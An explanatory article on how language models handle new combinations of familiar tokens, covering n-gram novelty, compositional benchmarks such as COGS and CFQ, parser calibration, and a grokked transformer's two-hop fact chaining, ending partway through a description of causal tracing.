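# How language models behave on new combinations of familiar tokens

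## What counts as a new combination, and what would count as a sign of it

A language model is a neural network trained on a large collection of text, the training corpus, to predict how a text continues. Users give it questions, code and half-finished sentences that almost never appear word for word in that corpus, so the model works mostly with new arrangements of familiar material. It often answers correctly because it has learned something general that covers the new arrangement, but it also produces an answer when it has learned nothing that applies.

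Researchers study this difference under the name compositional generalization, mostly by counting right and wrong answers. They can also test whether the network's activations, or the confidence of its output, change consistently when an input combines familiar parts in a way that training did not cover. A reliable sign of this kind would let a developer flag a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

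### From tokens to probabilities

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. For each entry, the model stores a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, sends these vectors through a stack of layers, which mix in information from other positions in the text. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with eight layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. An input of three tokens gives such a model 24 hidden states, which an experimenter can read out and compare.

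The simplest property of a hidden state is its norm, the length of the vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. To predict the next token, the model typically rescales its final hidden state to a standard size, compares it with every vocabulary entry and so obtains one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores *z* into probabilities:

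$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top score rises from 2 to 4, its probability becomes 94%. Because the model rescales its final hidden state before computing the scores, a small norm in that state does not by itself make the output less certain, so an experimenter has to measure norm and confidence separately.

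Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is usually calculated by multiplying the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%, so long answers get lower confidence whatever their content. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Networks can be very poorly calibrated. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network that classifies handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

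### Three kinds of novelty

An input can be new to a model because one of its tokens is new. Suppose a username appears thousands of times in the text used to build the vocabulary but never in the text used to train the model. The username then has its own token, but the model has no training examples from which to learn that token's vector. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how to detect such under-trained tokens automatically in language models.

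More often the input is compositionally novel, meaning that its parts all occurred in training but their combination did not. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) repeats a classic example from the philosophy of language: someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". A model that has learned how colour words modify nouns can process "brown cat" like any other such phrase, even if that phrase was not in its training data. It has a composition rule, a learned computation that produces the result of a combination from its parts, whichever parts they are.

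A new combination can also fall outside every rule the model has learned. Suppose the corpus includes the facts that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Lima, but neither fact appears as a step in a longer inference. If a user asks where Ana's teacher was born, that is a two-hop question, because answering it requires chaining the two facts through Ben, whom the question doesn't name. The model may fail to chain these two facts even if it has learned to chain others.

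"Brown cat" and the question about Ana look equally ordinary to a reader. The difference lies in the model's training data, and outsiders do not know in detail what most commercial models were trained on. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small models whose training data the experimenters wrote themselves.

The ability to handle new combinations by rule is called systematic generalization, or systematicity. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term in 1988 in an attack on neural networks as models of the mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that human abilities come in connected families, so anyone who grasps the form "A and B, therefore A" grasps it for any A and B. Someone relying on a phrasebook, by contrast, can know one sentence and not understand a very similar one. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017)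 makes the same point with an invented adjective. A person who learns "daxy" can immediately use it in endlessly many sentences.

Tests of systematicity commonly use the same items in training and testing, but combine them in the test in ways that did not occur in training (*Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, 2024). *Compositionality decomposed* adds two conditions for a pair of words. The model must have seen each word only in contexts without the other, and the pair must be plausible given the rest of the corpus, since failing on an implausible pair might be reasonable behaviour. The same paper notes that any model that gets an unseen sequence right has used some rule of recombination, but it may not be the rule the experimenter had in mind.

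Experiments differ in how much they withhold from training. Wang and colleagues divided their invented facts into two sets. Facts from both sets appeared in training as single statements, but only facts from the first set also appeared as steps in chains. An unseen chain of facts from the first set is an in-distribution combination, because its parts occurred in other chains during training. A chain of facts from the second set is an out-of-distribution combination, because its parts never occurred in any training chain. Their model eventually answered nearly all the in-distribution chains and none of the out-of-distribution ones. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" more loosely, for any unseen combination. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), for instance, applies the term to its whole test, which has sentences such as one with "hedgehog" as an object after training with "hedgehog" only as a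 subject.

The split describes the data, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned a composition rule. Wang and colleagues' model had suitable data from the start but learned the rule much later. Early in training, when it already reproduced its training examples almost perfectly, it had scored at most 9.2% on unseen in-distribution chains.

### Almost every long input is a new string

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ different sequences of length *n*. With *V* = 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion possible triples and about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. A training corpus can contain only a small fraction of the longer sequences. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists the full training data of the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct as 4.6 trillion tokens. At most one sequence of a given length starts at each token, so that corpus can contain at most about 4% of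 the possible triples and about one in every 2 × 10³⁴ of the possible ten-token sequences.

Counting every possible sequence exaggerates, because most are gibberish. A fairer calculation considers only plausible continuations. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, which they call a possibly strong assumption. That comes to 1.62 bits per token on average, so a passage of 24 tokens has roughly 2³⁹, or 500 billion, plausible versions. This is more than the 334 billion tokens in the Pile, the public collection they studied. They estimate that almost every sequence of 23 or more tokens in fresh text should be new.

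They also measured n-gram novelty, the share of runs of *n* consecutive tokens in a text that never occur in the corpus. In their toy example, the tokens are letters and the corpus is "hello" and "world". In the word "lloyd", one of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples, and both runs of four. They then built a search index over the whole Pile and compared 500 texts by Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, with human text from after the Pile was collected.

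| Run length | Possible sequences (V = 50,000) | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | about 10⁴⁷ | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | 99% | 100% |

The human column matters more here, since people write most of the text a model processes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Infini-gram* with a different approach. At each position in a human text, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in a 360-billion-token version of the Pile. The median was six tokens, so at a typical position the last seven tokens never occur as a sequence in that corpus.

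There are exceptions, mostly boilerplate. Pythia-12B, for example, reproduced a 64-token piece of a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Duplicates also appear in test data that is supposed to be new. Merrill and colleagues found that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents in the Pile's held-out set matched training text exactly.

### New strings and new combinations of meaning

If nearly every input of ordinary length is a new string, and models answer many of them well, the newness of a string can hardly explain why a model fails. New strings are also too easy to produce, since copying a program and renaming its variables creates a new string but leaves the program the same. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how this renaming disrupts exact search. Every changed name interrupts the match, so long passages break into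 short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

Paraphrase has the same effect in prose. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures novelty by the distance in meaning between a generated text and the closest passage in the corpus. A second network represents meaning as vectors. By this measure, the small open models SmolLM and SmolLM2 drew on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram counts had suggested.

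Merrill and colleagues treat n-gram novelty as a probable upper bound on novelty of meaning, because a passage that repeats the words presumably repeats the content too. That holds for long passages but is less safe for short phrases, whose meaning depends on context. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in stories by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and fit its context. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the ratings were "not creative". Some of these strings were new only because they were nonsense, such as "he tended at cloud finger". A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. Creativity is a stricter standard than a new combination of meanings, so these percentages do not apply directly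 to new combinations, but the ratings show that new wording and new content can each occur without the other.

Experiments on composition have the same problem, though it is harder to see. For example, a test might combine three operations on a string of letters: keeping only the vowels, taking the most frequent letter, and sorting alphabetically. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, several orders of these operations give the same result, so an "unseen" order may require nothing new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a combination as unseen only if its overall effect, from input to output, differs from that of every combination in training. The choice of definition greatly changed the results in the paper's experiments. Models that learned only from final answers scored near zero on sequences with new effects,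 but roughly 80% when training had contained equivalents of every test sequence.

Woydt and colleagues found a related problem in a prominent claim of success by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had trained a transformer on many small invented grammars. Apart from arbitrary labels, 179 of the 200 evaluation grammars used a combination of operations already found in the 100,000 training grammars. The model might still have learned general rules, but those 179 cases can't establish that it did. Anyone who claims that a hidden state reacts to a new combination first has to show that the combination was new in content, not just in its labels.

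### Three tests for a reliable signature

An internal signature is a measurable property of hidden states that differs between novel and familiar inputs, such as a smaller norm. To be useful as a warning, it should distinguish novel from familiar inputs individually, not just on average. It should also persist when the inputs have equal length and equally rare words, and it should indicate failure rather than just novelty. Confidence is a property of the output, but it can be tested in the same way.

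The standard measure of separation is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, if three novel inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the novel input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three familiar scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 78%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

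A difference between two groups' average scores can be statistically clear and still be of little use for classifying a single input. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres 0.2 standard deviations apart, the difference is about 14 standard errors from zero with 10,000 inputs per group, but the AUROC is only 56%. An AUROC of 90% would require centres 1.8 standard deviations apart.

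A good AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when novel inputs are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. Suppose a detector catches 80% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are novel, it raises 1,070 alarms, and 990 of them are false.

Controls are necessary because new combinations tend to differ from familiar ones in other ways too. An experimenter looking for a phrase that no corpus contains can easily end up choosing unusual words, and frequency itself affects how models behave. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia-12B predicts the last token of an n-gram better the more often that n-gram occurs in the Pile. Even common words differ widely in frequency, with "is" occurring there about 140 million times and "are" 29 million. Length also distorts scores, so Davydov and colleagues had to divide their similarity scores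 by the typical score of human text of the same length and domain before comparing them. A fair test of a signature matches novel and familiar inputs in word frequency and length, or varies the combination while keeping the words the same.

Failure is the hardest of the three to show, and many studies of detectors don't try to. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers on image classifiers usually justify their detectors as a way to catch errors, but score them on whether they recognise images from a different source. A classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly label a breed of ape that was absent from its training data. The usual scoring counts an alarm as a success in that case, even though the classifier made no error. When Jaeger and colleagues scored detectors on actual errors, the plain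 output probability did best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods.

The corresponding test for language models is whether, among unseen combinations, the score separates those the model gets wrong from those it gets right. If a norm shrank equally for "brown cat" and for the question about Ana's teacher, it would detect novelty but would not help predict the error.

A score can pass this test and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, but its right answers nearly always scored higher, so the AUROC for telling right from wrong was 97%. A threshold fitted to examples with known answers could catch most of those errors, but a user who read 86% as the chance that an answer was right would be misled.

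## Translating held-out sentences into logical forms

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning, such as a logical formula or a database query. It suits the study of new combinations because a program can generate the sentences from a grammar. The experimenter then knows exactly which combinations the training set lacks and has a correct translation of each sentence to compare with the model's answer.

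### How SCAN, COGS and CFQ withhold combinations

Systematic testing of this kind began with SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity*. SCAN pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Some splits of the data test commands that combine actions that never occurred together in training, and others test commands that require longer action sequences than any training command did.

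SCAN covers very little of English grammar, so Kim and Linzen built COGS from ordinary English sentences. They wrote a grammar that generates each sentence with its logical form. They used 24,000 sentences for training and 3,000 for an ordinary test. A separate generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of combination that the training set lacks. In the earlier hedgehog case, the noun occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject.

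| | Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | \*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄) |
| Generalization | The baby liked the hedgehog. | \*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄) |

The number after each *x* is the word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun that follows "the". The agent performs the action and the theme undergoes it. To translate the second sentence, a model must put the hedgehog's variable in the theme slot. The training set has many other nouns in that slot but never "hedgehog", so the test item is an out-of-distribution combination in the sense used here. The sentences in the ordinary test are also new strings, but they contain no deliberately withheld combination.

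CFQ, by Daniel Keysers and colleagues, uses questions whose translations are queries to Freebase, a large database of facts. It compares how often single parts ("atoms") and combinations of parts ("compounds") occur in the training and test sets, and a test combination may also appear in training. Compound divergence is the difference between the two sets' compound frequencies. Keysers and colleagues looked for splits that make this divergence as large as possible while keeping the atoms about equally common in both sets.

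Suppose a training set has 20 questions about two films. Nine ask who directed film A, nine who edited film B, one who directed B and one who edited A. In the test set these numbers are reversed, so nine questions ask who directed B and nine who edited A. Each verb and each film occurs ten times in each set, so the atom frequencies match. But the two questions that make up 90% of the test set make up only 10% of the training set.

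The test is designed so that a model that only learned to expect "directed" with film A would do badly. However, every pair in the test also occurred in training. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, whereas the combinations in their own generalization set never occurred in training. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) explains that researchers have since made splits with maximum compound divergence for SCAN too, treating patterns of actions as the compounds. COGS is more useful for studying internal signatures, because the experimenter can identify exactly which combination of word and role is new.

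### Known structures with new words, and new structures

The first COGS results, from 2020, are now mainly of historical interest. Kim and Linzen trained models of about ten million parameters each on COGS alone. Some were transformers and others were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The models translated 96 to 99% of the ordinary test sentences exactly right. But on the generalization set, the transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM that reads left to right 32%, and the LSTM that reads in both directions 16%.

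The runs behind these averages differed widely. Kim and Linzen trained every model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Overall generalization accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, and accuracy on individual kinds of combination varied greatly. The same combinations were withheld in every run, so a signature that depends only on what the training data lack would give the same warning whether or not the model had learned the relevant rule.

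Of the 21 kinds of combination, 18 are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a new place in a familiar sentence structure, as with the hedgehog. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and only subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). In the other two, test sentences nest phrases or clauses at least three levels deep, while training sentences nest them at most two levels deep. Accuracy on all three was at or near zero.

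Length explains part of the difficulty with deep nesting. In 90.3% of the errors on nested sentences, the model ended its output too early. Even in the ordinary test, the transformer got only 13% of answers longer than 95 tokens right. But length can't explain all the failures, because the models also failed on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", which is short and has a short translation.

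Models fail on the lexical tests partly because the withheld words are rare in training. In a variant of COGS, Kim and Linzen replaced the single training sentence for each withheld word with 100 different ones. "Hedgehog" still never occurred as an object, so the test combination was still new, but the transformer's accuracy on the generalization set rose from 35% to 63%. Some of the errors that looked like an inability to combine familiar words were evidently due to poor knowledge of the words themselves.

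Pretraining on large amounts of general text helps mostly with the lexical cases. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) further trained BART, a pretrained transformer, on COGS. It scored 77.5% on the generalization set, or 82.7% when trained with the 100 sentences per withheld word, but remained near zero on the structural types. A model with perfect scores on all 18 lexical types and zero on the three structural types would reach 85.7%. With the standard training set, the best pretrained sequence-to-sequence model in their comparison scored just below that, at 84.6%.

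Parsers with built-in rules of composition did far better. One, LeAR, reached 98.9%. Weißenhorn and colleagues adapted another, the AM parser, in which a neural network assigns each word a fragment of meaning and fixed operations join the fragments. It reached 98.4% with pretrained word vectors and the larger training set. With the standard training set, the same configuration averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of nearly 23 points, so the built-in rules did not make the learned part of the system reliable.

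The scores for pretrained models date from 2021 and 2022. The BART model in this experiment has 139 million parameters, so its failures may not carry over to today's much larger models. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still describes large language models as unreliable on new combinations of familiar components, but as motivation for its work, not as a measurement.

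SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, adds 17 structural types. They cover deeper nesting, modifiers in new positions, several kinds of question and one type of relative clause, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026). *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports that the AM parser, nearly perfect at its best on COGS, gets 70.8% on SLOG. The three structural types in COGS were evidently too few to show that a parser could handle new structures in general.

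### Whether a parser's confidence follows its accuracy

COGS scores show how many translations a parser gets right, but not whether it is less confident in the wrong ones. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) studied the confidence of semantic parsers on four datasets. In SMCalFlow and TreeDST, the model turns people's instructions to a digital assistant into small programs that carry them out. In Spider and CoSQL, it turns questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Most of the parsers were pretrained transformers with 60 to 770 million parameters, trained further on one of the datasets.

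The model's confidence in a token is the highest probability it gives to any entry in its vocabulary. For a whole program, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used the lowest confidence among its tokens rather than the product of their probabilities. One wrong token can make a whole program wrong, and an average can hide that token among many easy ones, such as brackets.

They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For *n* predictions sorted into *m* groups, *B*₁ to *B*ₘ,

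$$\text{ECE} = 100\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ᵢ| is the number of predictions in group *i*. Suppose a parser makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 40% are right. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Perfect calibration gives zero.

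The parsers were fairly well calibrated on the assistant datasets. T5-small, the smallest of the transformers, had a token-level expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.27 on SMCalFlow. For whole programs, T5-large had an ECE of 8.29 when confidence was measured by the least confident token and 18.01 when it was averaged over all tokens. Every parser was substantially overconfident on the SQL datasets, and T5-small's token-level ECE on Spider was 7.64.

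Spider's much smaller training set explains little of the difference from SMCalFlow. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained T5-small on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the size of Spider's training set, its ECE rose to just 2.40. The scoring explains some of the difference. They counted an SQL program as wrong if it differed at all from the reference, even if it only used single instead of double quotation marks and returned the same result. When programs were judged by the results of running them, T5-base was still overconfident, but less so.

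The most relevant analysis compares the parser's confidence with how unfamiliar the input is. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained a small LSTM language model on each dataset's training questions or instructions and used it to compute the perplexity of every test input. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They grouped the test inputs by the parser's confidence and compared the groups' average perplexity, confidence and accuracy.

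On SMCalFlow, accuracy and confidence fell at a similar rate as perplexity rose. On Spider, accuracy was only weakly related to perplexity, but confidence increased with it, so a user who relied on confidence to catch unfamiliar questions would have been misled. Semantic parsers therefore do not always become less confident as their input becomes less familiar.

Neither result isolates the effect of new combinations. A sentence can have high perplexity because its words are rare, its phrasing is unusual or its topic is new, even when the combination is ordinary. In the two Spider groups with the highest perplexity, many tokens, such as names of countries, had not occurred in training. Leaving those groups out did not change the overall pattern, but it did not separate the remaining influences.

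### Confidence in parts of a graph

A parser can also have high confidence in most of a sentence and low confidence in one phrase. Lin, Liu and Shang measured this for a T5 parser that translates sentences into graphs (*Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification*, 2023). In the graph of "The boy wants the girl to believe him", the nodes stand for concepts such as the boy and the wanting, and the edges show who wants or believes what.

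The parser writes the graph as a string, and each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. But in the graph, a node depends mainly on the node it is attached to, which may be much earlier in the string. To obtain a probability for each node and edge, Lin and colleagues compared the parser's five best candidate graphs and gave the more probable ones more weight. A node that appears in only one unlikely candidate gets a low overall probability, even if the parser gave it a high probability within that candidate.

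They trained the parser on Wall Street Journal articles and tested it on other articles from the newspaper and on seven other collections, including Wikipedia entries, customer emails and hotel bookings. On a scale from 0 to 100 for matching the correct graph, it scored 96.6 on the newspaper articles and averaged 91.5 on the other seven collections.

On two of those collections, Lin and colleagues sorted the predicted nodes and edges into equal-sized groups by probability. In the groups with the lowest probability, fewer than half of the predictions were right. A rule-based parser got over 90% of the same nodes and edges right, so these parts of the graphs were not inherently hard. Because T5's low-probability predictions still tended to be wrong on text unlike the training data, Lin and colleagues combined the two parsers, relying more on the rules where T5's probabilities were low. This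 raised the average on the seven outside collections to 94.6.

The parser assigned most nodes and edges a probability above 99.999%, and the comparison leaves these out. It therefore shows that low probability is a sign of error, but not how many errors the parser made with near certainty. A warning based on confidence would miss those errors.

The new collections also differ from newspaper articles in topic, vocabulary and style, so an unfamiliar word may have caused a wrong node in a hotel booking. Like the calibration study, this study does not separate the effect of unseen combinations from the effects of other shifts.

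COGS suggests a way to test whether a parser is less confident when a familiar noun appears in a new grammatical role. An experimenter could compare the parser's confidence on "The baby liked the hedgehog", when "hedgehog" had never been an object in training, with its confidence on the same sentence with a noun that had. The two sentences would have the same structure and length. The standard training set would not work because the withheld words are also extremely rare in it. "Hedgehog" and the other noun would have to occur equally often and differ only in whether they had appeared as objects.

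### Why ReaCT cannot show that novelty lowers confidence

*Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Zheng and Lapata, 2022) introduces ReaCT, a translation benchmark that uses uncertainty to choose its test sentences. ReaCT uses naturally occurring language rather than sentences generated from a grammar. Zheng and Lapata took one collection of German–English translations as training data and searched a second, much larger one for test sentences that combine familiar material in new ways.

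Zheng and Lapata first discarded every sentence with a word that occurs fewer than three times in the training data, which left about 1.3 million sentences. They then computed the smallest number of familiar pieces that can form each sentence, where a piece is any word or run of words that occurs more than three times in training. A sentence's compositional degree is this number divided by its length in tokens. "But what can we do about this?" consists of two such pieces and has eight tokens including the question mark, so its degree is 2/8, or 0.25. "Please report all changes here." needs five pieces for six tokens, so its degree is 0.83. They kept the 60,000 sentences with the highest degree.

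In the last step, Zheng and Lapata trained ten transformers that differed only in their random initial weights, and measured how much the ten disagreed about each sentence. Disagreement indicates that the training data did not determine how to translate the sentence. This differs from the probability that a single model assigns to its own answer. The 2,000 sentences with the most disagreement were mostly illegible, full of typos and abbreviations, so they removed them. They drew the 3,000 test sentences at random from the next 18,000.

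ReaCT is hard for a standard transformer, which scored 11.4 BLEU on it, compared with 36.0 on ordinary test sentences from the training collection. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Concluding from ReaCT that new combinations make models uncertain would be circular, because Zheng and Lapata chose its sentences for being ones on which models disagreed. They set aside 40,000 sentences with a similarly high compositional degree on which the ten models agreed more. Uncertainty would therefore be higher on ReaCT than on ordinary sentences even if novelty and uncertainty were unrelated in the original pool.

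Sentences with the same compositional degree can differ widely in uncertainty. In the selection, "Please report all changes here." and "You have disabled your javascript!" both have a degree of 0.83, but their uncertainty scores are 0.054 and 0.274. Two examples can't establish a trend. It would be more informative to compare compositional degree with disagreement across the whole pool, before any selection by uncertainty, with word frequency and subject matter held constant.

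### Predicting a phrase's hidden state from its parts

The studies so far look at the model's output. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, looked for a sign of composition in the hidden states. If a model has learned what "twice" does, the same transformation should turn its hidden state for "jump" into its hidden state for "jump twice", and its hidden state for "walk" into its hidden state for "walk twice".

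In mathematics, a map that preserves an operation in this way is a homomorphism. The logarithm is a familiar example, since log(2 × 8) equals log 2 + log 8. One can multiply first and then take the logarithm, or take logarithms first and then add them. An and Du's homomorphism error measures how far a model's hidden states are from having this property. For two expressions *a* and *b* that combine into a longer one, *ab*, the error at a given layer is

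$$\text{HE} = \text{average of } \text{MSE}\bigl(h_{ab},\ f(h_a, h_b)\bigr) \text{ over many pairs}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state for the expression named in its subscript, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The function *f* predicts the state of the whole expression from the states of its parts.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands in the style of SCAN, such as "look then walk". They then collected phrases and their parts from the training data, read out the hidden states, and trained an operator to predict each phrase's state from the states of its parts. The residual is the part of the phrase's state that the operator could not predict. They repeated this with three types of operator, from a linear map to a small neural network, and averaged the results so that the score would not depend on one assumed form of composition.

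An and Du trained models on commands with two actions and tested them on commands with 5 to 12. To vary how well the models generalized, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", at random positions in the training commands but not the test commands. As they added more of these words, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, while the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The error for the connector "then" hardly changed.

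In a curve fitted to the averages at each noise level, modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy between levels (R² = 0.73). This relationship is strong, but accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and An and Du did not use the curve to predict the accuracy of other models. Since the test commands were all much longer than the training commands, the experiment is better evidence about how models handle length than about how they handle pairs of words that had never occurred together.

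In a further experiment, they added the modifier error to the training objective. Accuracy improved (p = 0.023), which suggests that the error is related to something that matters for generalization.

It is less clear exactly what this measure captures. An and Du define the state of "jump twice" as the average of the states at "jump" and "twice". In the version they used during training, the operator receives both states as input. If they come from the same sentence, the operator can predict the phrase's state perfectly by averaging them, whatever the model has learned about "twice". The error would then mostly reflect how well the operator was fitted. In the definition they give for measurement, the operator for "twice" receives only the state of "jump". It must predict the state at "twice" from that, so the error depends on how much the state at "twice" varies with context. Random words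 in the training commands could increase this variation without changing how the model composes meanings.

Homomorphism error is also a score for a whole model, averaged over many phrases from the training data. An and Du used it to compare models trained under different conditions. Unlike detectors that measure how far one hidden state lies from those of the training data, it doesn't flag individual inputs. One could keep the trained operator fixed and compute the residual for one unseen phrase at a time. That residual would be a candidate for an internal signature, but it would still have to separate the unseen phrases a model gets wrong from those it gets right, and An and Du's averages don't include that comparison.

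## Chaining two facts: why some unseen pairs work and others fail

Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on invented facts. On unseen combinations, it eventually answered nearly all in-distribution chains and no out-of-distribution ones, so success and failure can be compared within one network. The researchers traced the difference to where the network stores its facts. Later studies have tested this explanation by changing the network or its training data.

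### The facts and the chains

The facts come from a random knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose labelled arrows are facts. The main version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Twenty arrows leave each entity, each with a different relation and a random target, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two arrows in a row form a chain:

$$(h, r_1, b)\ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

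The model is given *h*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ and must predict *t* as the next token. The bridge entity *b* is not in the input, and the model cannot output it before predicting *t*.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 95% of the single facts to the in-distribution set and 5% to the out-of-distribution set. The in-distribution facts can form roughly 722,000 chains. At a ratio of 7.2 training chains per in-distribution fact, they trained on 273,600 of these chains, or about 38%, chosen at random, and tested on others. Only about 2,000 chains were available for the out-of-distribution test.

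The real tokens are arbitrary symbols, but names make the design easier to follow. Suppose that Elif's sister is Dina.

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts in training | Carlos's doctor is Dina. Dina's birthplace is Oslo. | Ana's teacher is Ben. Ben's birthplace is Lima. |
| Training chains that use these facts | Carlos's doctor's employer is Femi. Elif's sister's birthplace is Oslo. | None |
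| Test question | Carlos, doctor, birthplace → ? | Ana, teacher, birthplace → ? |

Neither test question occurs in training. But the training data includes a chain whose first step is the fact about Carlos's doctor and another whose second step is the fact about Dina's birthplace. The facts about Ana and Ben appear only on their own. The split applies to facts, not people, so most of Ben's other facts are in-distribution, and he can be the bridge in many training chains, though none that use his birthplace.

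### Learning the rule long after the examples

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of both the single facts and the trained chains right. Its accuracy on unseen in-distribution chains was at most 9.2% by then, but it kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers use the term "grokking" for improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. Accuracy on out-of-distribution chains was still zero after 2 million steps. Both tests use only unseen combinations, so novelty alone does not determine whether the model succeeds.

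The delay depends on the training data. With 18 chains per in-distribution fact, about 95% of all possible chains, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen chains before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of chains to facts fixed did not have this effect, and larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues also found that the model learned more slowly when each entity had a two-token name, as many real entities do. None of these changes raised out-of-distribution accuracy above zero.

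### Where the network looks up the second fact

Wang and colleagues used two methods to study how the network processes a chain. One is the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one. The experimenter applies the model's last normalisation step, compares the result with every vocabulary entry and checks which token scores highest. If the layer-5 state at "doctor" gives "Dina", the network has already retrieved the bridge entity at that point.

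But an entity that can be read from a hidden state may have no effect on the answer. Causal tracing tests for an effect in three steps:

1. The experimenter runs the model on "Carlos, doctor, birthplace", records all its hidden states and gets the answer "Oslo".
2. The experimenter replaces "doctor" with another relation that leads to a different answer, such as "landlord", and records the hidden states again.
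3. The experimenter runs the original question once more, but replaces one hidden state, such as the one at "doctor" in layer 5, with the corresponding state from the "landlord" run.

If replacing the state changes the answer from "Oslo", that state contributed to the original answer. The share of questions whose answer changes measures how strong the effect is. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to 300 trained chains at different stages of training.

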